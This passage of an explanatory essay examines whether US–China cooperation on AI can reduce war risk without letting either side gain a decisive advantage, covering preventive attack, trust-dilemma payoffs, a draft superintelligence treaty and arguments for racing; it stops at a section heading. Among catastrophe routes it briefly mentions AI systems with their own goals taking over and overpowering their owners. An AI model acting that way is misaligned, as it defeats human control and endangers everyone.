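# Can cooperation on AI lower the risk of war without letting a rival gain a decisive advantage?

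## The two risks and how they are connected

States are competing to develop artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. Governments want it for economic growth, intelligence work and their armed forces, and many officials and researchers expect far more capable systems than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds it at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the recommendation as a sign that the idea of a race was spreading in US politics.

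Competition between states over AI could lead to war, and it could leave one state so far ahead that the others can no longer resist it. Writers on the subject usually add that developers might lose control of their AI systems. That risk matters to relations between states partly because it makes winning the race less valuable. Cooperation between rivals could in principle make war less likely, but a state that cooperates may slow itself down, and a rival that cheats on the agreement or never signed it may then pull ahead.

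### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for such a large lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". A state does not meet this demanding standard just by having a faster-growing economy or a better air force than its rivals.

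The advantage also depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels and point out that an actor at level 30 might dominate a competitor at level 15 but not one at level 29. The first actor to reach a given technology may therefore lack a decisive advantage, because the runner-up may be close behind.

A decisive advantage from AGI might consist of four capabilities, all hypothetical, that its advocates have claimed for it: military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's political system. The political scientist Karl Mueller lists these in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

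Katzke and Futerman focus on the military form, which they call a decisive military advantage, and set two conditions for it. The gain in capability must be abrupt, since gradual gains would give other states time to catch up or interfere. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, which rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. As long as China or the United States keeps that ability, no rival can conquer it without suffering intolerable losses. Whether AI could ever remove that ability is disputed, and the political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI will not.

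### Two routes to war

A war over AI could begin because a government chose to attack, or it could grow out of errors. Both involve escalation. HCSS, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, distinguishes vertical escalation, in which the fighting or threats become more intense, from horizontal escalation, in which a crisis spreads to other places, times or domains. Responding to a cyberattack with a missile strike is vertical escalation, while responding with a blockade on the other side of the world is horizontal.

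The deliberate route is preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be much weaker later. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, uses the term loosely to cover armed force and associated means such as cyberattack, whether the aim is to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to eliminate a threat altogether. The targets could be data centres, chip foundries, power supplies, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. A missile strike would be obvious at once, but the victim of subtle sabotage might never learn who was responsible. A preventive attack in this broad sense need not start a war. Whether it does depends largely on how destructive it is and how clearly the victim can identify the attacker. Katzke and Futerman write of "preemptive" attacks, a word that strategists usually reserve for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack.

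Both the state that has fallen behind and the leader may have a motive to attack, since the leader could strike to stop others from catching up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think a preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A promise of good behaviour would not remove either motive, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

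Unintended escalation comes from error, malfunction, speed or misreading. A policy brief by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes how failures in military AI could cause it. An offensive operation that uses AI, or that interferes with an enemy's AI, might set off unforeseen failures. An insecure or badly trained system might give commanders false information that they then act on. In another of the brief's scenarios, a government discovers as conflict approaches that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. Unsure whether its forces would still work or survive, it may escalate on purpose. Militaries adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but they then face uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

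Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that faster military decisions leave more room for errors of judgement and less time for a hotline call. They also allow that well-trained AI systems might give more reliable advice than people do, so it is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower the risk of war.

Mueller says in a footnote to his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that wars do not start by accident, and that the historical evidence for this is strong. If he is right, a malfunction affects the risk of war through what it leads leaders to believe. This is compatible with the case CSET describes, in which a government finds its systems compromised and deliberately escalates, because escalation is still a decision even if the fault was accidental. But it counts against the simpler idea that malfunctioning machines could start a war nobody chose.

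The two routes to war call for different remedies. Unintended escalation can happen between states that don't fear domination, and with AI far less capable than AGI. A state may launch a preventive attack even when every system works and every message gets through. A hotline might even make such an attack more likely if it conveys convincing evidence that the other side is about to win.

### Why the two risks can pull against each other

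RAND, the American research organisation, has built a mathematical model in which a state decides whether to accelerate towards AGI by weighing the benefits it sees in moving first against the risks. Some of those risks come from the rival's reaction. A state may speed up because it fears falling behind, but if its project could deliver a decisive advantage, the rival will see this too and have a reason to stop the project by force before it succeeds.

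Katzke and Futerman look for a way out of this and find three, none of them comfortable for an advocate of racing:

- The rival might not have grasped what superintelligence would mean. In that case it is not racing, and the main reason to race against it disappears.
- The project might stay secret. They think this unlikely, given the energy, supply chains, construction and staff it would need.
- The rival might think its own chances of winning are good enough to wait. This requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

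Espionage makes the position harder still. If the rival can steal the work, the lead shrinks. If it cannot, force becomes more attractive.

All of this depends on both states believing that leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through many economies has little reason to bomb a data centre. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, adds that China's leaders might prefer to follow closely behind American firms and concentrate on putting the technology to use. An attack would then destroy research that Beijing hoped to copy. He argues more generally that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to stability than the facts about it, so even a mistaken belief that a rival is close to dominance could lead to an attack.

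Even a cautious government might press on with AI development, because holding back is also dangerous. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance that building it would lead to a fatal loss of control. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not, which would end in either the same loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that regards all these outcomes as equally bad will go ahead, since 10 is less than 20. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse that decision. By the same reasoning, leaders may accept a real chance of war if they think restraint carries a larger chance of subjection.

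Reducing one risk does not always increase the other. Fear of a rival's dominance is the main motive for preventive attack, so a measure that convincingly kept either side from dominating would lower both risks. The hard cases are measures that restrict one side more than the other, or that only one side follows.

A country can also make war less likely without its rival's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that an attacker would have less to gain. But this resilience would not in itself limit what a rival can build.

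### Four levels of cooperation

"Cooperation on AI" covers arrangements that differ greatly in how much they require of a state. The least demanding are talks, such as those between the US and China on AI, and incident warnings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) explored confidence-building measures, such as shared information and notifications about AI-enabled systems, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. These measures aim to lower the risk that unintended escalation leads to war, but they do not restrict the race for capability.

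Rules on military use go further, because they restrict what armed forces may do with AI. CSET proposes restraint in offensive operations that use AI, and in operations against an adversary's AI systems, where the danger of escalation is significant. It also suggests that militaries consider keeping AI out of some areas of decision-making. Katzke and Futerman would cover military drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems able to design bioweapons in separate agreements. Most such rules aim to reduce the risk of war, again mainly by making unintended escalation less likely, though a strict ban on a powerful weapon could also narrow a rival's military lead.

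Under verified limits on development, states restrict whether the most advanced AI systems are built or how fast they improve, and check that others do the same. Katzke and Futerman would confine a treaty on such limits to frontier general-purpose projects, because AI as a whole is too widespread and too mixed with civilian life to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider both a collective decision not to build AGI and milder rules such as mandatory safety tests, which don't cap capability. Capability caps are meant to lower the risk that a rival gains a decisive advantage and, by removing the motive for preventive attack, the risk of war. Safety tests alone would reduce both risks much less.

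The most ambitious level of cooperation is a shared project or a promise to share the benefits. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum essay, argues for a joint AI programme under multilateral oversight, on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance when AI will become decisive, so rivals left to themselves have an incentive to strike early. A shared project is meant to reduce both risks, because no state would hold the decisive capability alone and none would gain by attacking a programme it was part of. A less ambitious version would keep the projects separate but share technology or revenue. Under either arrangement, a partner could leave and keep what it had learned.

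### What an independent mechanism would be

A state that fears a rival's decisive advantage can protect itself in two familiar ways. It can stay ahead, or threaten to sabotage or bomb any project that comes too close. An independent mechanism lowers the chance of such an advantage without relying on the state's own lead or on threats of force. The agreement itself would have to make a forbidden project hard to hide and slow to complete, impose a non-military penalty for it, or give the rival a share in something it would lose by leaving.

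Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar words when they conclude that cooperation "may provide independent means for lowering this risk". "This risk" could mean a rival's decisive advantage or military escalation, and the body of their paper uses the phrase for escalation. They say separately that verification and enforcement can reduce the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. They mention enforcement through severe economic sanctions, which would count as independent in the sense above, but they concede that concrete proposals are scarce.

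Many agreements that seem not to depend on force still rely on an implicit threat of it. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of war may be enough to enforce a treaty on superintelligence. If so, the treaty reduces uncertainty about what each side is doing, but fear of attack still restrains them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* tries to avoid that dependence by replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A useful test for any proposal is to ask what would still hold the rival back if one's own side had lost its lead and could not attack the rival's data centres.

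There are four competing positions on how to handle the two risks: mutual restraint, staying ahead, deterrence by threatened sabotage, and limited agreements between rivals who keep competing. Their supporters disagree on six questions: whether a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage; whether states would attack to stop a rival's project; whether hotlines and rules prevent unintended escalation; whether inspectors can check compliance without exposing secrets; how an agreement could keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage; and who gains from a slowdown, and therefore whether both sides would sign.

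## The case for mutual restraint

Supporters of mutual restraint want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, at least for now, and to check that each side keeps the agreement. They expect this to lower both the risk of war and the risk that a rival gains a decisive advantage, by removing the fear of domination that makes an attack tempting. Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that restraint serves the national interest, because racing is a bad bet for the state that races, even if it would probably win.

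### The argument from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman call their argument an internal critique. They start from the premises of people who want America to race to build superintelligence, and ask what else follows from them. They do not try to show that superintelligence is possible or would be decisive.

The case for mutual restraint rests on two premises. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational actors that care above all about their own survival. This is a form of defensive realism, the theory that states arm mainly to avoid being conquered rather than to conquer others. Advocates of racing need both premises too, because coming second would be bearable if superintelligence were not decisive, and a rival unaware of its importance would not be racing.

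The first consequence is a motive for preventive attack. A full nuclear exchange would leave China no better off than American dominance would, but Beijing might judge that a limited attack would stay limited because Washington would also want to avoid nuclear war. Tighter security would not remove the danger. To keep out spies, the American project would probably have to gather its staff and machines in a few guarded sites, which are easier to destroy in one attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, though this is weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

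If the American project survives, its builders still have to control the system they have made. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise makes failure both worse and more likely, though they take no view on how likely it is overall. Failure would be worse because a system able to overpower the armed forces of a great power could also overpower its owner. It would be more likely because a decisive lead requires a sudden jump in capability. A control method that works on one generation of systems may not work on systems many times more capable, and after a sudden jump there would be little time to devise another. Competition also shifts resources from research on control to work on capability.

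The last danger is domestic, because a system that lets a state dominate other states also lets whoever runs it dominate everyone at home, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think a successful coup would become far more likely. A race would also make the project hurried and secret, so the public would have little say in how it was built. This matters because American advocates usually justify the race as a defence of liberal democracy. It is less clear that this danger would deter Beijing, since Chinese leaders have no liberal constitution to protect, though they might well fear a faction or company that controlled such a system.

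An internal critique applies only to people who accept its premises. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually can accept every step of the argument and still want America to keep a general lead in technology, an aim that Katzke and Futerman treat as separate from a race to superintelligence. The three dangers are also not enough to determine whether racing is worse than letting a rival win, because that depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes.

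### Dangers that the winner would share

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by a different route. On their definition, a state races when its AI policy is driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. It therefore avoids rules that would slow it down, and tries to slow its competitors. They start by granting that AGI would be decisive, and list five ways in which it could still end in catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

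- AI systems with goals of their own take over.
- A small group uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- A run of disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand over control to AI bit by bit, because anyone who doesn't will lose out to competitors.

Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act as their users or designers intend, would fully address only the first of these five. They rest on different assumptions, so a reader who doubts one has little reason to dismiss the rest. Any of them could arise again with later systems. Several call for laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to establish however fast the technology moves.

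Advocates of racing argue that faster AI progress also speeds up safety research, because researchers get better systems to study and to work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they learn less at every level of capability. This assumes that the amount of safety work done per month stays the same, which could change if AI systems did such research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's systems stay within the range that it knows how to handle. Testing can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but this is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

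Advocates of mutual restraint also question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, since theft or sabotage could keep any lead small. A rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems might still create a large lead, but it would also make it more likely that no government controls the result, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage.

No government can know beforehand that it would win an AI race. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that officials cannot tell which technical approach will work next, what a rival has built in secret, or what its spies have already taken. The essay's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went unnoticed inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. This uncertainty is a reason not to stake national survival on a race. It may also help to keep the peace,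 because a state that isn't sure it is losing has less reason to do something desperate, such as setting off a nuclear explosion high above the sea off a rival's coast, which could wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. If uncertainty does hold states back, an agreement that revealed exactly who was ahead could do harm, so the essay favours inspection that discloses some facts and leaves others hidden.

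Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, and they think no state is in that position. As of mid-2025, they saw little government investment in the most advanced AI, and people were still moving freely between leading laboratories and countries. They also cited research that found no support for the claim that China was racing to AGI. Those facts could change quickly, but the argument does not depend on them alone. A state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race, and so may create the threat it wanted to guard against.

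### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

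Whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how four payoffs compare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum label a state's payoffs N (neither state races), R (both race), UR (unilateral racing, where it races alone) and UN (unilateral non-racing, where it alone holds back). In both games, N is better than R, and R is better than UN. The only difference is that racing alone is better than mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma (UR > N) and worse in a trust dilemma (N > UR).

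Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these numbers:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 for each | 0 for this state, 2 for the other |
| This state races | 2 for this state, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, as in the version above. Where the row state cooperates and the column state defects, the entry is "2,0". By the usual convention, the row player's payoff comes first, so the cooperating state would get 2, and cooperating would be its best choice whatever the other did. That contradicts the text, which has a state race if its rival races.

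### How much trust restraint needs

A government rarely knows what its rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A state that holds back can expect pN + (1 − p)UN, and a state that races can expect pUR + (1 − p)R. Holding back is therefore better when p(N − UR) is greater than (1 − p)(R − UN). In a trust dilemma this means

p > (R − UN) / [(R − UN) + (N − UR)]

R − UN is what a state loses by trusting a rival that then races, and N − UR is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs put these losses at 1 and 8, so a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/(1 + 8), or 1/9. It should therefore hold back even if it thinks the odds are seven to one that its rival will cheat. Katzke and Futerman don't work out this figure, but they conclude that verification could be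 far from perfect and still be good enough.

They also say that the necessary level of trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is only partly right, because the gap between mutual restraint and racing alone matters just as much. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint (N), 9.5 for racing alone (UR), 1 for mutual racing (R) and 0 for restraint while the rival races (UN). Mutual restraint is still ten times as good as a mutual race, yet a state would now have to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. The argument is weakest on the gap between mutual restraint and racing alone, because a state that races alone faces less pressure to cut corners on safety than one in a close race, so its risk of losing control may be lower.

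The premise of a decisive advantage also has opposing effects on how much trust a state needs. It makes racing more dangerous, through war and loss of control, which lowers UR and the trust required. But it also makes trusting a rival that cheats disastrous, which lowers UN and raises the trust required. The 1/9 figure is so low partly because Katzke and Futerman rate a mutual race, at 1, as nearly as bad as holding back alone, at 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, UR could fall below UN, and a state that preferred mutual restraint to racing alone should hold back even if it knew that its rival would race.

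Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin their main argument with a prisoner's dilemma and change one kind of payoff at a time. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each step.

| Step in the argument | N | UR | R | UN | Restraint is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never better |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never better |
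| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never better, but equal if p = 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

After the second step, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a mutual race make that outcome worse, but they give neither state a reason to hold back on its own. The third step makes racing alone worth the same as mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly true because it no longer does better in every case. But it never does worse. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 3 whether it races or not, and a state with any doubt should race.

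The argument therefore depends entirely on the last step, which changes only the value of mutual restraint, from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise it because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might make military escalation less likely. A government may fairly count the benefits of an agreement when it decides whether to seek one, but the increase assumes that the agreement works, and its size is a guess. If mutual restraint were worth 4, a state would need to put the chance of its rival's restraint above 50 per cent to justify its own restraint. If it were worth 3.1, the chance would have to be above 91 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on anything but the order of the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, that order shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between zero and certainty, so neither 1/9 nor 1/3 is an estimate of how much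 the United States needs to trust China.

The formula treats p as fixed, so it leaves out what may be the best argument for restraint, that one state's choice affects the other's. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival holds back even if the first state races. With the payoffs in the third row, restraint is then the better choice if it raises that chance above about 47 per cent. So even a game that seems to favour racing can favour restraint, provided the rival can see the restraint and has time to respond.

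Two suspicious governments could use verification to make restraint visible. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise would bind a state whose survival was at stake. Verification doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets a state see that its rival has started to race and do the same, so a state that cheats ends up in a mutual race instead of racing alone. They expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to tell apart from most civilian AI, and they note that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. They also suggest that inspections matter mainly at the start, and that trust would then grow as each side watched the other comply.

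### A rival that wants to dominate

All this assumes that states want security. A government that wants to dominate others will prefer racing while its rival holds back to mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma. It will cheat even if it trusts its rival. One such state is enough to make mutual restraint fail, because the other will race to avoid being the only one holding back. Two states that want only security may also race if each suspects the other of wanting to dominate.

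Katzke and Futerman assume defensive realism without arguing for it, so they have no direct answer. They can fairly say that people who want America to race ahead in AI usually claim to be acting in self-defence. But to explain why China and Russia would feel threatened, Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A Chinese planner who read that might reasonably doubt that America was only defending itself.

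Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even a government seeking dominance has a reason to hold back, because it cannot dominate anyone if it loses control of its AI. This will persuade only a government that takes that danger seriously. For other governments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the more tempting it is to race, the more an agreement needs verification and enforcement. A penalty can make cheating unattractive even to a state that would like to dominate, so cooperation does not have to rest on trust in the rival's motives.

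The reply can work under their own payoffs. In the second row of the table, racing alone is worth only 1 more than mutual restraint, so any penalty greater than 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The risk of detection could have the same effect. If discovery turns a secret race into an open one, which is worth 1 to each side, a chance of discovery above one in three makes cheating worse than complying. In reality, a decisive advantage might be worth far more to an ambitious government than it is in the table, and discovery would have to come before the advantage was complete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that enforcement would have to be very strong.

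### The fullest draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a possible agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They mainly fear that developers will lose control of superintelligence and that it will kill everyone. They argue that a halt to its development would also reduce other dangers, including wars that start because new capabilities undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first.

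Each party would agree not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows which advance would go too far, parties would also give up any work that brought superintelligence materially closer. They would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and monitor most AI chips, but existing AI would stay in use. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research and to last for decades if necessary. Before lifting it, they would want a research field that had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

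The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by only the two powers might hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up. Countries outside the coalition would have no access to AI chips or the equipment to make them. The two powers would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign. It might follow the rules without being a party, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

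Scher and colleagues write that the political will for this does not exist. As of mid-2025, in their judgement, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore describe one path by which governments might get there, and present it as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The two heads of state make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips and to develop methods of verification.
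2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking how the other uses its chips.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment, and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
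6. They build superintelligence with safeguards in place.

The early stages suit a trust dilemma because each gives the two sides some evidence about the other before either has much to lose. But they take time, and both countries can keep racing in the meantime. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, since chips will spread, governments may build secret facilities, and better methods will reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs.

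The draft is much tougher on enforcement than Katzke and Futerman, who think rational states would have little need of it. A state that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, which the accused must provide within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions" against a project that aims at superintelligence, whether or not the state behind it has signed. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

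The drafters spell this out because they regard the threat as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They have in mind leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them, so the threat also addresses the problem of a state that wants to dominate. It may be the only enforcement the draft provides against the two leading powers. The council must agree by consensus to surprise inspections of suspected sites, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. For the same reason, the council is unlikely to condemn one of its own two members. A strike on a suspected site would not need prior approval, but the council would review it afterwards under the same consensus rule.

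A party may leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. In that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest that negotiators could add stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

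## The case for staying ahead

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would require the United States to stop work in a field where it leads. People who want America to stay ahead think this is a bad trade, because the country would give up a lead it already has in return for only a promise that its rival will comply. Some of them want an eventual agreement with China, but only after America has effectively won the race.

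### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made the case for staying ahead in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died.

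Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI progress became very rapid. He argues that nuclear weapons would not save the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could disable its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down. But if he is roughly right, a country that fell behind in superintelligence could not compensate with other strengths, the way it can when it falls behind in stealth aircraft.

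Aschenbrenner thinks America could lose its lead. In 2024 he expected China to build power plants and data centres faster than America, and to steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. Dubach later checked his forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. In particular, Aschenbrenner expected tighter security, but Washington has loosened its export controls.

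Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any two rival governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that it could decide which of them predominates. Each will be strongly tempted to cheat and will know that the other is too. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on all warheads would have been far less stable, because a state that broke it could quickly have gained military superiority over the others. He thinks limits on AI would be unstable in the same way, since a few months of secret work might be enough to win.

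A lead would give America time to deal with the dangers of the technology itself. It might need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power from building better systems to making them safe. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. With a two-year lead America could do this without falling behind, but two months would not be enough.

He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, where America offered help with civilian nuclear power and backed the rules with its military strength. That precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. America had a nuclear monopoly from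 1945 to 1949 but could not persuade the Soviet Union to forgo nuclear weapons. The later treaty mostly bound weaker states, and the Soviet Union was already a nuclear power when it helped write it.

### What American officials have said

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was a new Manhattan Project. Congress would fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a priority rating for their supplies. All twelve commissioners approved the report. They define AGI partly as a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

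Two of the commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). When the interviewer asked about loss of control, Michael Kuiken agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That reply addresses who should control AGI, but not the possibility that nobody can. His better argument was the advice he had given his colleagues, which was to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them.

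The Trump administration has adopted the language of winning, but its aim is closer to a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, his advisers Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio write that the AI race "is America's to win".

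The distinction became harder to see in September 2026, when Trump and his officials began to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton, who heads the force, as telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A few days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar*, he had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models because he thought it unsound for America to back away while other countries carried on. He compared AI to aviation, where America had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. These remarks show that the government means to lead, but they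 don't commit it to Aschenbrenner's view that a lead would be decisive, or to his plan for using one.

### Cheating, racing and buying time

Advocates of staying ahead often treat three claims as one: that the rival will cheat, that it will race no matter what America does, and that a lead provides time and bargaining power. Each claim rests on different evidence and would lead to a different policy.

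On cheating, the commissioners accuse China of "blatant disregard for global norms and international agreements". Their examples concern trade rules and violence against Philippine ships in disputed waters, so they show less about how China would treat an agreement that protected it from American dominance. Aschenbrenner's point about temptation is stronger, but it applies to Washington as well. Either way, if one side expects the other to cheat, that is first of all a reason to ask for better inspection. When Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, Senator Mike Rounds objected that it could leave America six months to a year behind unless China showed evidence of pausing too. He also doubted that anyone could enforce it, as Fox News reported in *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*. Proof of Chinese compliance would at least have met his first objection.

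Inspection wouldn't help against a rival that races regardless, because it would never sign an agreement, or would leave as soon as that suited it. America could then only try to slow the rival down, for instance by withholding chips. Representative Jay Obernolte told Fox News that adversaries would certainly carry on through a pause, but the evidence for so strong a claim is thin. Kuiken's advice to expect surprises is a sensible rule for acting without evidence, but it isn't evidence of what China will do. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" China's leaders woke up to AGI, and he expected visible leaps in capability and huge investments to wake them. On his account, a Chinese race would be partly a response to what American companies had done.

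The claim that a lead gives a country time and bargaining power is the most robust of the three, because it would hold even against an honest rival. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has given the bargaining part some support. In remarks that VOA reported after the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, he said that America was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought the summit's modest results (further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents) might be close to the most that the relationship would allow. A larger lead might make China more willing to accept limits, though McGuire did not say so, and he still saw dialogue as a useful way to build confidence.

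### Ten per cent against twenty

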